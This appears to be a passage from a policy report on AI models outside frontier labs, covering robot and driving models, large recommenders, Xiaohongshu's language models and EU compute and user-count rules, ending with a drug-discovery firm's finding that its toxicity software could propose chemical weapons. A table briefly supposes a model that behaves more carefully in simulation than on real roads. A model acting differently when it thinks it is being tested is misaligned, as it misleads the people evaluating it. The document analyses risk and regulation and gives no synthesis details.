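Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could transfer a delicate skill to a different robot. They had recordings of people folding laundry with a small, light, two-armed robot, but none with the UR5e, a pair of longer and much heavier industrial arms. They asked the model to fold a T-shirt with the UR5e. For comparison, they recruited ten of their most experienced operators, who had controlled robots remotely for 375 hours on average but had never folded a shirt with those arms.

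| | Success rate | Average share of the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators, first attempts | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| π0.7 | 80% | 85.6% |

π0.7 also changed its technique. Operators of the small robot usually tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

The result is impressive but narrower than it sounds, because the model had seen the UR5e do other tasks and only the combination of robot and task was new. The operators were also at a disadvantage that practice would presumably have reduced. Across the experiments, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks it had trained on, and 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

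Physical Intelligence's engineers discovered one of π0.7's skills by trying it. They asked the model to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. It made a reasonable attempt but did not finish, and did much better when someone talked it through the steps. After a long search for how the model knew what an air fryer was, the engineers found two recordings of a robot closing one and some data from a public collection, according to *π0.7* (2026). Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data they cannot say for certain which tasks are new to the model, so they could not have listed its skills from their own records.

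Physical Intelligence also has a commercial reason to keep making its model more general. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of the robot data, performance on new tasks fell sharply, but removing a random fifth did much less harm. A company that wants its robot to work in an unfamiliar kitchen therefore has to collect data on more kinds of task.

In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began to let others fine-tune its latest models and run them over the internet. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows partners using them for cooking, dairy work and an unmanned wheel loader that fills dump trucks in Utah. One firm taught its robot to smooth the edges of metal parts after four days of work with the service. Physical Intelligence can see much of this use because most of the models run on servers it manages, but it can't see how people use π0 and π0.5, whose weights it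 has given away.

### How much compute robot models use

In its data to July 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest robot models for handling objects typically used about 1% as much training compute as frontier models in other fields. It counted all the training behind any parameters that affect the robot's movements, even when another company trained the base model.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
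|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10^22 |
| Helix | Figure AI | February 2025 | 8.8 × 10^22 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | Nvidia | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| Cosmos-Predict1-7B, adapted for robot control | Nvidia (base model) | June 2025 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Grok 4, for comparison | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 |

Most of the compute in such totals comes from the base model. Epoch estimates that the largest robot-specific training effort, for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5, used about 10^23 FLOP, which leaves about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP for all earlier training. The robot training therefore added about a fifth to the compute already used. A company that added the same share to another developer's model would stay below the EU's one-third threshold for modifiers.

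Epoch could not estimate the compute for most of the robot models it considered, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics. Its figures don't include driving models, and there seems to be no comparable public estimate for them. The small model in a Waymo car is a poor guide to how much compute Waymo uses, because Waymo distilled it from a much larger model.

Epoch's trend line shows the training compute of robot models growing about 4.5-fold a year. If the trend had continued, the largest robot model would have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the second half of 2026. Physical Intelligence does not seem to have kept up with the trend. Its π0.7 is built on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which Google reported training on about 4 trillion tokens. That works out to 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Physical Intelligence would have had to add about a hundred times that much compute to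 reach 10^25.

Other companies are training on more data or building larger models. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained DYNA-2 on more than a million hours of video filmed from a person's point of view. A start-up released a robot model with 50 billion parameters in October 2026, ten times as many as π0.7, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence*. Suppose a company combined the two, and turned each second of video into one image of 256 tokens. A million hours would give 9.2 × 10^11 tokens:

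6 × (5 × 10^10) × (9.2 × 10^11) ≈ 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is less than 3% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With ten images per second it would be about 28%. Robot companies are therefore unlikely to cross the threshold with video alone unless they use much larger models or far more footage.

These companies are more likely to reach the frontier by adopting another company's model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) observed in August that robot laboratories mostly used small vision-language models, which were good enough to parse commands and identify objects, so frontier progress had only a weak effect on robots. Three months later, general language models held the first two places in an index of robot control, ahead of every dedicated robot model, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*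 (2026). Playground, which sells robot evaluations, credits GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 with most of the recent gain. Across five benchmarks, the share of tasks on which the best system succeeded at least 80% of the time rose from 17% in August 2025 to 25% a year later and 43% by November 2026. The leading systems are expensive and slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

### What vehicle safety practice tests

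Makers of driverless cars organise much of their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, describes what such an argument should cover, including machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of people around the vehicle. The company must state and support its safety claims, and an independent assessor checks the argument. The standard does not set a crash rate that the product must meet.

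ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work while the software fails to recognise a pedestrian in an odd costume. Engineers look for such situations, reduce the danger and then search for ones they have not thought of. Waymo's simulated scenes, including one of a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex, serve this purpose. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to drive itself safely.

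Under ISO 10218, whoever installs a factory robot should assess the whole workplace, including the tool on the arm and the people nearby, because a robot that is safe with a sponge may not be safe with a knife. This is harder to do when the same model runs on dozens of customers' machines.

Crash rates provide a check on the argument. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, Waymo found reductions of 92%, 83% and 82% in three categories of crash: those that caused serious injury or worse, those that set off an airbag, and those that caused any injury. The 92% is presumably for serious injuries, since Waymo had earlier reported a more than ten-fold reduction in those.

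These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars drive more safely than people do in those cities, although Waymo made the comparison itself. They also combine results from many software versions. A new version has driven no miles when Waymo decides whether to release it, so the company must rely on simulation and the rest of its safety case. Waymo says it puts an improved version on the road only after using its safety framework to confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk".

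### What it leaves out

A safety case for a taxi covers the stated use, carrying passengers, so it can be complete without covering any of the following:

| Left out | How it could arise in a driving or robot model |
|---|---|
| Skills outside the intended task | The base model keeps general knowledge, or varied training produces skills that nobody planned |
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Someone gets access to the language part of the model, or uses a robot for dangerous laboratory work |
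| Deception | The model recognises a simulated road and drives more carefully there than on a real one |
| Use by other parties | A customer fine-tunes the model for a task that its developer never assessed |

Waymo has little reason to worry about the problem in the last row, because it operates the cars itself and does not share the model. That problem is the main one for Physical Intelligence, because its customers choose the tasks. Neither company's main documents on these models report a dangerous-capability evaluation.

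Researchers have begun to test language models that control robots, but most of these tests don't measure whether a model could help someone cause harm. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in 2025, tests whether a model can recognise that an action would be harmful or unwanted, using scenes based partly on hospital injury reports. With the best set of written rules, models' judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time, which was better than with no rules. The benchmark would help a company judge whether a robot might put bleach near food, but it doesn't show whether the robot could help someone make a poison.

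Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for severe risks in the company's models, tested the physical abilities of general language models directly by giving them control of simulated robots and a real four-legged one (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, *Claude plays robotics*, 2026). The models could set the motors themselves, write a program to do so, train a new controller, or give orders to an existing one. The combined score, where higher is better, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview.

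The connection between the model and the robot mattered as much as the choice of model. When a model moved a simulated arm directly, it completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. No model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. The simulation paused while the model computed its next action, because balancing a legged robot takes about 83 decisions a second and the models made fewer than one. With a ready-made walking controller, the best configuration scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks.

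Berman and colleagues also had language models supervise a vision-language-action model. Older language models interfered so much that it lost most of its usefulness. The best recent ones still made it slightly worse at tasks it could do alone, but helped it with tasks it could not. A robotics company that has thoroughly tested its own model would therefore not know what that model can do when a customer has a strong language model supervise it.

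Anthropic published those results in July 2026, and by November general models led Playground's index. Anthropic and Playground used different tests, so the scores are not directly comparable. But if a robot company concluded in the summer that chatbots could not control its machines, it should check again.

### Steering and joint movements under the EU criterion

A model that puts out only steering commands or joint movements does not meet the European Commission's usual indication of a general-purpose model, which requires language, or images or video made from text. Many of these companies' models put out more than movements, however:

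| Model | What it puts out | Meets the output criterion? | Above 10^23 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's onboard driving model | paths for the car | no | unknown |
| Waymo's driving vision-language model | interpretations of the scene, including text | yes | unknown |
| Waymo World Model | camera and lidar scenes from written prompts | probably | unknown |
| π0.7 | joint movements, and probably text | probably | probably |
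| Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5 | joint movements | no, if only the movements count | yes |

The entry for Waymo's vision-language model relies on Tsui's slides, which list "rationales" and text among the model's outputs. Passengers never see this text, but it still counts because the criterion concerns what a model can generate.

π0.7 is a closer case. The robot receives only movements, but Physical Intelligence uses a second model with the same design to write the step-by-step instructions. The training data also included written answers to questions about pictures. The language part can therefore probably still write, though perhaps not well. As for compute, the Gemma base took about 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so training on another 130 billion tokens would have brought the total to 10^23.

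That would not automatically make Physical Intelligence a provider, because Google did the first part of the training. Regulators would presume that the company had become one only if it had added a third of the compute used to train Gemma, about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP or a trillion tokens. It has not published enough to show whether it did. It would also have to offer the model in the EU, and the customer locations it names are all outside the EU, in Japan, Switzerland and the United States. Waymo's duties would also depend on whether it used its models to provide a service in the EU.

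The Act's definition depends on the range of tasks a model can perform, not the kind of output it produces. Physical Intelligence describes π0.7 as a general-purpose model that "can perform a wide range of dexterous tasks". That description would make it hard for a lawyer to argue that folding shirts, making espresso and peeling vegetables are all one task, moving objects. A future robot model with no language output could therefore be general in the ordinary sense and still fall outside the Commission's indication, unless a regulator applied the definition directly.

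Physical Intelligence would probably not have to test π0.7 for severe risks, because training its base model took only about a hundredth of the compute at which the EU requires such tests.

### Whether a driving model needs frontier tests

The case against such tests is good for a model like the one in a Waymo car. The model is small enough to run on the vehicle. It outputs paths, so an evaluator who wanted to check its knowledge of pathogens could not ask it a question or read an answer. The effort would be better spent testing how the car behaves around pedestrians. The same argument applies to most factory robots, which repeat a few movements in a controlled space.

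It is much weaker for the large model that Waymo distilled the small one from. If that model came from Gemini's weights, an employee or a thief with access to it might be able to use it as a general language model. Waymo would need to check whether the driving training had weakened the model's refusals, and to protect the weights as carefully as Google protects Gemini's. It would not need to repeat every test Google DeepMind runs on Gemini.

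A different concern is that a general robot model and a model that gives people instructions could each pass their own safety tests but be more dangerous together. Some of the tests described earlier measure whether a model can guide a novice through laboratory work. A robot that can follow spoken instructions and handle unfamiliar equipment could supply some of the practical skill that the novice lacks. π0.7 is far from capable of this. It needed coaching to load an air fryer, and it fails 20 to 40% of the time on new tasks.

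The gap between π0.7's success rates on trained tasks (roughly 90%) and untrained tasks (60 to 80%) is therefore worth watching. If a later version did about as well on tasks for which the company had no data as on trained ones, its engineers could no longer describe what the robot can do by listing what they had taught it, and a safety case that depends on such a list would fail. Physical Intelligence already measures both rates, so it would only have to decide in advance how small a gap should prompt wider tests.

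A change in the base model would be even easier to notice, because somebody would have to sign the licence or download the weights. A robotics company that replaced a 4-billion-parameter base with a frontier model would gain most of that model's knowledge at once. Engineers could measure how much of it survived the robot training by asking the model the same general science and programming questions before and after. If the scores barely fell, the company would have a general language model that can also move a robot, and it would need to run the tests that other developers run on such models.

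## Recommender companies: Meta, Kuaishou, Xiaohongshu and Zalando

A model that chooses posts, videos or advertisements outputs only a score for each item or an ordered list, which is even narrower than a robot's output. Some of these models now train on thousands of the newest chips, so a feed company could pass 10^25 FLOP without coming under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. Feed companies also employ language-model teams. In July 2026, a system from one of these teams at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

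### Treating clicks like words

Each time someone opens an app, its recommender picks a few items from an enormous stock, usually in stages. Retrieval quickly narrows the stock to thousands of candidates, and ranking then estimates how likely the user is to click on, watch or buy each one. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has to do this for thousands of ads within milliseconds, according to its paper *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026).

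For about a decade, the industry's models relied on thousands of features designed by engineers, such as how often a user had clicked on posts about a given topic. These models stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters, as Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, found at Meta. They replaced most of the features with a single chronological record of what each user saw and did. One user's record might begin like this:

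cooking video, watched to the end; football clip, skipped; bread recipe, ?

For ranking, the model fills in the question mark by estimating:

p(next action | item 1, action 1, item 2, action 2, ..., next item)

For retrieval, it predicts the next item itself, which NVIDIA writes as P(next_item | user_history). A language model learns similarly, by predicting the next token, but it chooses from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. A recommender chooses among billions of items, and new ones appear every minute. It also has far more data. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens over one to two months, and Zhai and colleagues point out that the largest platforms record a few orders of magnitude more than that every day.

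The largest model had 1.5 trillion parameters. It raised the main measure of engagement by 12.4% in A/B tests, which give the new model to one random group of users and the old model to another. Meta put such models into several parts of a platform with billions of users.

The new models also kept improving with more compute. Zhai and colleagues measured ranking error by a score called normalised entropy, where lower is better, and fitted this curve:

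error = 0.549 − 0.0053 × ln C

C is the training compute per day, in units of 10^15 operations. Doubling C lowers the error by about 0.0037. Zhai and colleagues say that a reduction of 0.001 generally improves the main business metrics by 0.5%, so each doubling would improve those metrics by roughly 1.8%, at least within the range they tested. For a company with a large advertising business, a 1.8% gain can pay for a lot of chips, which gives it a reason to keep scaling up that has nothing to do with AGI.

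In 2024 these models still used far less compute than frontier models. The largest used about as much in a year as GPT-3 or Meta's Llama 2 took in total to train. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a thirtieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### GEM and OneRec

Meta (2025) introduced its Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) as a foundation model on the scale of a large language model. Meta uses GEM to help train the other models in its ads system, much as Waymo uses its large driving model to train the small one in the car.

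GEM has trillions of "sparse" parameters and billions of "dense" ones. The sparse parameters work like a lookup table, with a row of numbers for each of many users, ads and other items, and each training example uses only a few rows. The dense parameters do most of the arithmetic, so the sparse ones should be left out of the usual compute formula.

By August 2026 GEM was training on "several thousand" of the latest chips, according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026). Meta had quadrupled the training compute in twelve months and doubled utilisation to between 20 and 25%. Better utilisation accounts for a factor of two, so the remaining factor of two must have come from more chips, faster chips or longer training. Meta expects the next doubling in efficiency to come faster as it uses AI agents to automate some of the engineering.

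The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou went further and replaced the separate stages with one model, OneRec, which generates a whole list of videos for a session. It used ten times as much compute as the company's earlier recommendation model, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), and by mid-2025 it handled a quarter of the app's requests. The running cost still fell to 10.6% of the old system's because Kuaishou no longer had to store data and pass it between stages, according to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025).

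| System | What the company measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's sequence model, 2024 | main engagement measure | +12.4% |
| GEM, second quarter of 2025 | ad conversions on Instagram | about +5% |
| GEM, second quarter of 2025 | ad conversions on Facebook Feed | about +3% |
| OneRec, 2025 | time spent in the Kuaishou app | +0.54% |
| OneRec, 2025 | time spent in Kuaishou's Lite app | +1.24% |
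| OneRec, 2025 | total watch time | +1.68% |

The GEM figures come from BestMediaInfo's *Inside GEM, Meta's ads foundation model that boosts conversions*. A conversion is usually a purchase or a sign-up. The rows measure different things, so the table doesn't show that Meta's 2024 model changed behaviour more than OneRec did. Raising one kind of click by 12% is probably much easier than raising the total time people spend in an app by 1%.

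### Whether GEM has reached 10^25 FLOP

Meta's figures are enough to work out how long GEM would take to reach the EU's threshold, although they do not include the exact number of chips or the length of a training run.

The chips' speed is the least certain input. One of Meta's custom routines for GEM performs 1.145 × 10^15 operations per second while keeping about 97% of the relevant circuits busy, which implies a practical peak of about 1.2 × 10^15. It ran on Nvidia B200s limited to 750 watts, according to PyTorch's *Generalized Dot-Product Attention*. Nvidia's nominal peak for the B200 is about 2.25 × 10^15 in the same number format. Meta may have calculated its utilisation from either peak, so the table uses both.

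| Chips | Peak (operations per second) | Utilisation | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 20% | 161 |
| 5,000 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 22.5% | 86 |
| 5,000 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 22.5% | 46 |
| 7,000 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 25% | 29 |

GEM would therefore pass 10^25 FLOP after between one and five months of training. A run of a few weeks would probably stay below the threshold, but if compute quadrupled again, the run a year later could exceed it.

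The length of the run may not be well defined. Companies commonly train recommenders on new data as it arrives, so there is no final run to measure. Zhai and colleagues therefore reported compute per year. Ball and Ramakrishnan foresaw the same difficulty for language models. If Meta trained GEM continuously on 5,000 chips, the total would grow by 4 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP a year and pass even California's threshold of 10^26 in the second or third year.

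GEM could do that without meeting the Commission's usual indication of a general-purpose model, because it outputs the probability that someone will click on an ad, not language, images or video. It would also be hard to argue that Meta designed GEM for generality of output, as California's definition requires, because GEM predicts responses to ads and does not write them. This is so even though Meta calls GEM a "foundation model", the statute's own term, and the model's name includes the word "generative".

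The exclusion is sensible for weapons and cyberattacks, since GEM cannot answer questions such as how to culture a pathogen. It would become doubtful if Meta built a recommender on a language model, or trained a recommender to discuss its suggestions with users. NVIDIA expects the newer sequence-based designs to be easier to combine with language models. An engineer might see adding written explanations as a small product improvement, but it could bring a model that had already used more than 10^25 FLOP within the Commission's indication.

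### Xiaohongshu: from lifestyle posts to the Mathematical Olympiad

A feed company is more likely to meet the AI Act's definition through its language-model team. Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote, runs an app similar to Instagram where people share advice on travel, weddings, home renovation and raising children. It released its first open language model in June 2025. The model had 14 billion active parameters and trained on 11.2 trillion tokens, according to rednote-hilab's *dots.llm1 Technical Report* (2025):

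6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × (1.12 × 10^13) ≈ 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about nine times the threshold at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose, and less than a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk. Pre-training took 1.46 million chip-hours, according to The Decoder's *Rednote releases its first open-source LLM with a Mixture-of-Experts architecture*. Renting the chips at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier would cost less than $3 million.

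Thirteen months later a Xiaohongshu system scored 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in Shanghai. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 the year before. Contestants have to write complete proofs, and the organisers keep the problems secret beforehand, so a team cannot train on them. Only seven people got full marks in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026). Few people would have named Xiaohongshu or Huawei as a leading AI laboratory, but a Huawei system also scored 100%, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026).

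The score came from a larger system than the model anyone can download. Xiaohongshu's laboratory, dots studio, took a branch of a model called dots3-note preview and built software around it that generated proofs, used tools to find faults in them and sent them back for revision. Some coverage credited the public model with the result. *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026) corrects this. A company that tested only the downloadable model could underestimate what its own engineers can do with it.

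The laboratory released the weights on 14 August. By its own figures, the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 by 81.4 to 72.1 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and by 80.4 to 62.2 on a test of following instructions. It was weaker at programming, scoring 61 on SWE-bench Pro against 69.2 for Opus 4.8. OpenAI and Anthropic had newer models by then. Van Weelie also notes that about half of the rivals' scores in the laboratory's table carry an unexplained asterisk. Even so, if the scores are roughly right, the model was probably within Brundage and colleagues' twelve-month limit in several areas.

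Xiaohongshu very likely trained dots3-note preview with less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The model has 16 billion active parameters, according to dots studio's *dots3-note-prev*, so pre-training would have to cover 104 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. With the 35 trillion tokens that Meituan used for LongCat-2.0, pre-training would take 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Yet dots3-note preview's published scores are slightly higher than LongCat-2.0's on SWE-bench Pro (61 against 59.5) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (75.1 against 70.8). A rule based on compute could therefore apply to Meituan and miss Xiaohongshu, although their models are about equally good at software tasks.

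Dots3-note preview is also the smallest model in its family. Chen reports two larger versions, jazz and aria. A version with three times as many active parameters would reach the threshold after about 35 trillion tokens.

Xiaohongshu explains this work by its users' needs. The laboratory's motto is roughly "create frontier intelligence, answer life's questions", so it claims both a frontier goal and an everyday purpose, unlike Meituan's chief executive. A wedding plan can't be marked right or wrong like a mathematical proof, and planning may take days and have to change when the venue cancels. An ordinary reward at the end of such a task can't teach the model which of its hundreds of steps were good.

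The laboratory's training method, TEMPO, divides a task that lasts tens of hours into stages. At the end of each stage, the same model that performs the task acts as its critic. It reasons about the situation, checks it with tools, and estimates how much more reward it will get. Training uses that estimate immediately instead of waiting for the task to end, so the model learns to judge its progress as well as to act. The laboratory reports that TEMPO's average score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, was 20.6% higher than that of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Van Weelie found this figure only in a chart caption, with no measure of how much the results varied.

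If the method works, it would improve more than wedding plans, because an agent that can work for many hours and notice when it has gone wrong is also more useful for mathematics, software and cyberattacks. 凤凰网 describes the model playing *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game absent from its training. The model guessed what the cards did, tested its guesses, wrote the results in its memory and reached level 33. Frontier laboratories examine long autonomous work closely when they assess severe risk. Xiaohongshu's team has a strong commercial reason to improve this ability, and the two benchmarks it released with the model test searching from a vague request and handling everyday tasks over 20 to 30 stages.

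At release, the model card listed no dangerous-capability evaluations. It included a promise of a full report "soon". That report could contain such evaluations, but anyone could download the weights before it appeared.

### The risk of influence

Recommenders exist to influence what people do, and neither compute nor a mathematics score measures that influence. A ranking model estimates the probability that a particular person will act in a particular way if the app shows them a particular item. By showing the items with the highest estimates, a company uses a model of people's behaviour to change that behaviour. The same method could spread a political message or keep a teenager awake, whether or not anyone at the company intended it.

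For someone who spends two hours a day in an app, the 0.54% that OneRec added is 39 seconds a day. Across 100 million such people, that is more than a million hours a day.

An A/B test directly measures influence, so these companies are better equipped to study it than a language-model laboratory is. The hard part is choosing what to measure. The published results for Meta's and Kuaishou's models cover engagement, time spent and conversions. A 5% rise in purchases could mean that people found more things they wanted or that the ads reached them at a weak moment, and the conversion rate would be the same in either case. To distinguish the two, a company could follow the test's two groups for months and compare refunds, complaints, sleep or what people say about their own use of the app. Companies may do some of this privately.

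Zhai and colleagues suggest that their approach could reduce clickbait and fake news, because a model that reads a user's whole history could connect a decision today with an outcome much later. That is plausible if the company chooses an outcome that matters to the user, but the same model would work just as well for maximising what a person spends over five years.

Compute would be a poor trigger for testing such effects, because a feed can use less of it without becoming less influential. Kuaishou's next design reached similar accuracy to conventional designs with a tenth of the operations, according to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). The number of people a system reaches would be a better trigger, and the EU already uses it in another law.

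### Status by user count: Zalando and Amazon

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms above a small size to publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months. Once a platform exceeds 45 million, about 10% of the population, the European Commission can designate it a "very large online platform", and stricter duties begin four months later. Article 34 then requires the company to assess whether its service endangers, for example, elections, minors or mental health, and how its recommender contributes. It must do this at least once a year, and before introducing any feature likely to affect those risks critically. Facebook and Instagram are both designated, so Meta must examine their influence however GEM is classified.

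Two retailers, including the German fashion shop Zalando, objected that they did not belong in this group. The Commission designated Zalando in April 2023, and Zalando was the first platform to challenge its designation in court, Kroet (2025) reported in *Online retailer Zalando bound by strictest EU platform rules*. Zalando complained that the Commission had "failed to acknowledge our mainly retail business model", according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court dismisses Zalando’s action against its designation under DSA*.

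Zalando sells its own stock, which the DSA's platform rules do not cover, and also runs a marketplace for other sellers, which the rules do cover. Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation* explains that the company argued people who dealt only with Zalando itself should not count as users of a platform. The Commission had counted more than 83 million users, while Zalando put the relevant number at about 30 million, based on the value of outside sellers' sales.

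The EU's General Court agreed that only the outside sellers' part of the business was a platform, but still ruled against Zalando on 3 September 2025. The test is how many people were exposed to outside sellers' information, including people who looked but did not buy. Zalando could not tell which of its 83 million users had been exposed. For some products it showed the same page whoever the seller was, and shoppers learned the seller's name only after choosing a size. The Commission was therefore entitled to count all of them, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025).

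Zalando would have stayed below the threshold, without proving its figure of 30 million, if it had shown that about 38 million of its users had never seen an outside seller's listing. Records of which pages people viewed, and who was selling on them, might have settled this. Its engineers had designed the shop so that the seller hardly mattered to the customer, and that choice later decided the company's legal status.

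Amazon challenged the law rather than its user count. It argued that applying the rule for designating platforms to marketplaces like its own violated its freedom to conduct a business, its right to property, its right to equal treatment and other fundamental rights. A German e-commerce association supported Amazon, and a European consumer organisation supported the Commission, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Case analysis CJEU Amazon T-367/23* (2026). The General Court dismissed the case on 19 November 2025. It accepted that the duties interfere with a company's freedom and can be expensive, but found the interference justified, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025). The court held that legislators could reasonably conclude that a marketplace with more than 45 million users might expose a large part of the population to illegal goods.

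In both cases, the Court judged the retailer by what could happen to its users at that scale and did not exempt it because of its main line of business. Zalando said it would appeal to the Court of Justice (Law Society Gazette, *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge*), and Amazon said it intended to do the same (SpaceDaily, *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules*, 2025).

A designated company must offer a version of its recommender that does not rely on profiling, keep a public archive of its ads, and give researchers access to certain data. Under Article 41 of the DSA, it must also set up a compliance department that is independent of the business units and whose head reports directly to the company's management body. This gives someone at the company the job of asking what harm it could do, even if its directors still think of it as a shop. The General Court's press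 releases do not describe how Zalando and Amazon reorganised to meet these duties.

The AI Act has no equivalent of the user count that platforms publish every six months. Zalando's disagreement with the Commission came to light because they had a number to argue about. A company that wrongly leaves out half of its training compute may therefore never have to defend its total.

The Zalando ruling does not bind regulators interpreting the AI Act, but it suggests that companies may need to record compute separately for each use. Suppose a feed company trains one model on both posts and user clicks, uses it to write text and rank videos, and records only the total chip-hours. If the company later argued that most of the compute went into ranking and should not count, it would not have the records to show how much did.

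## Collaborations Pharmaceuticals: a drug discovery company that was asked to look

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses machine learning to look for medicines for rare and infectious diseases. It learned what else its software could do because someone invited its chief executive to give a talk. Its models were far too small and specialised to meet any of the compute thresholds, but they turned out to be relevant to one of the gravest risks that frontier laboratories test for, which is help with making chemical weapons.

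### What the company believed about its work

Sean Ekins founded the company in 2015. It employs just over a dozen people and relies mostly on research grants, including nearly $17 million in federal money since 2016, according to WRAL TechWire. A company of that size is unlikely to pay anyone to think about misuse. Ekins called misuse "the last thing on my mind" in NCBiotech's *Collaborations Pharmaceuticals Featured in New Netflix Documentary, Highlights Risks of AI*.

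Much of the company's work was predicting which molecules are poisonous, so that chemists could discard toxic drug candidates before anyone spent money making them. The better a model is at this, the more information it contains about what makes a molecule dangerous. The company's scientists had worked with that information for years without seeing it as a security matter.

They explained why in a March 2022 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, part of which Ekins reproduces in a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. They had been vaguely aware of security concerns about pathogens and poisons, but thought these applied to people who handled dangerous substances and not to them, because "we primarily operate in a virtual setting". They had always treated toxicity as a defect to remove. Even their projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not led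 them to ask whether the concerns applied to their own work.

Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist at the company, told Chemistry World that the team later looked for guidelines on the ethical use of machine learning in chemistry and found none. He had never seen a chemistry paper of this kind discuss misuse, although papers on new language models sometimes discussed it for more than a page.

### The invitation

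Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on new technologies that might affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. In 2020 the organisers asked the company to speak about how AI for drug discovery could be misused, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Ekins thinks they chose him because of his work on modelling toxicity. If so, outsiders concerned with weapons saw a potential for misuse in his published research before he did.

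Urbina and his colleagues were puzzled at first because their work was meant to produce medicines. When they talked it over, they saw "within five minutes of our conversation" how someone could use the software to cause harm. They ran the software overnight to test the idea, and it generated thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

Urbina found the experience surreal because it was so much like ordinary work. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," he told Scientific American. A manager watching the company's computers for unusual activity would therefore have noticed little.

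The scientists took five minutes to find a risk that the company had overlooked for years, which suggests that they already had all the knowledge they needed and lacked only a reason to apply it. Shahar Avin, who studies risk at the University of Cambridge, told Chemistry World that he was less surprised by the result than by how much it shocked the drug discovery community. He said that a company that trusts its model to predict toxicity should find it fairly natural to ask what happens if somebody uses those predictions to cause harm. The question came as an afterthought, which he saw as a sign of how far behind the field was.

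### Whom it told, and what it changed

Ekins and Urbina wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program. They did not narrow down the results or make any of the molecules. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right to stop once they had shown that the threat was plausible.

They reported the result to the people who had asked for it. Ekins recalled that when he spoke at the Swiss conference, "you could almost hear a pin drop". In January 2022 he discussed the subject at a public event with Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher and co-author of the article, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

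Publication was slower and more careful. According to Ekins's slides, Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the article before submission. The authors had already left out sensitive details, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more. The process took five months. Even with advice from weapons experts, the authors did not fully control when the information came out, because the journal accidentally released the article before telling them.

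The company had a dozen employees and no established channel for a discovery like this, but governments responded quickly. Ekins briefed White House officials in the month of publication. In June he spoke to the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, and at a workshop at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The FBI telephoned. WRAL TechWire reports that he also met with the CIA and the departments of Defense and State.

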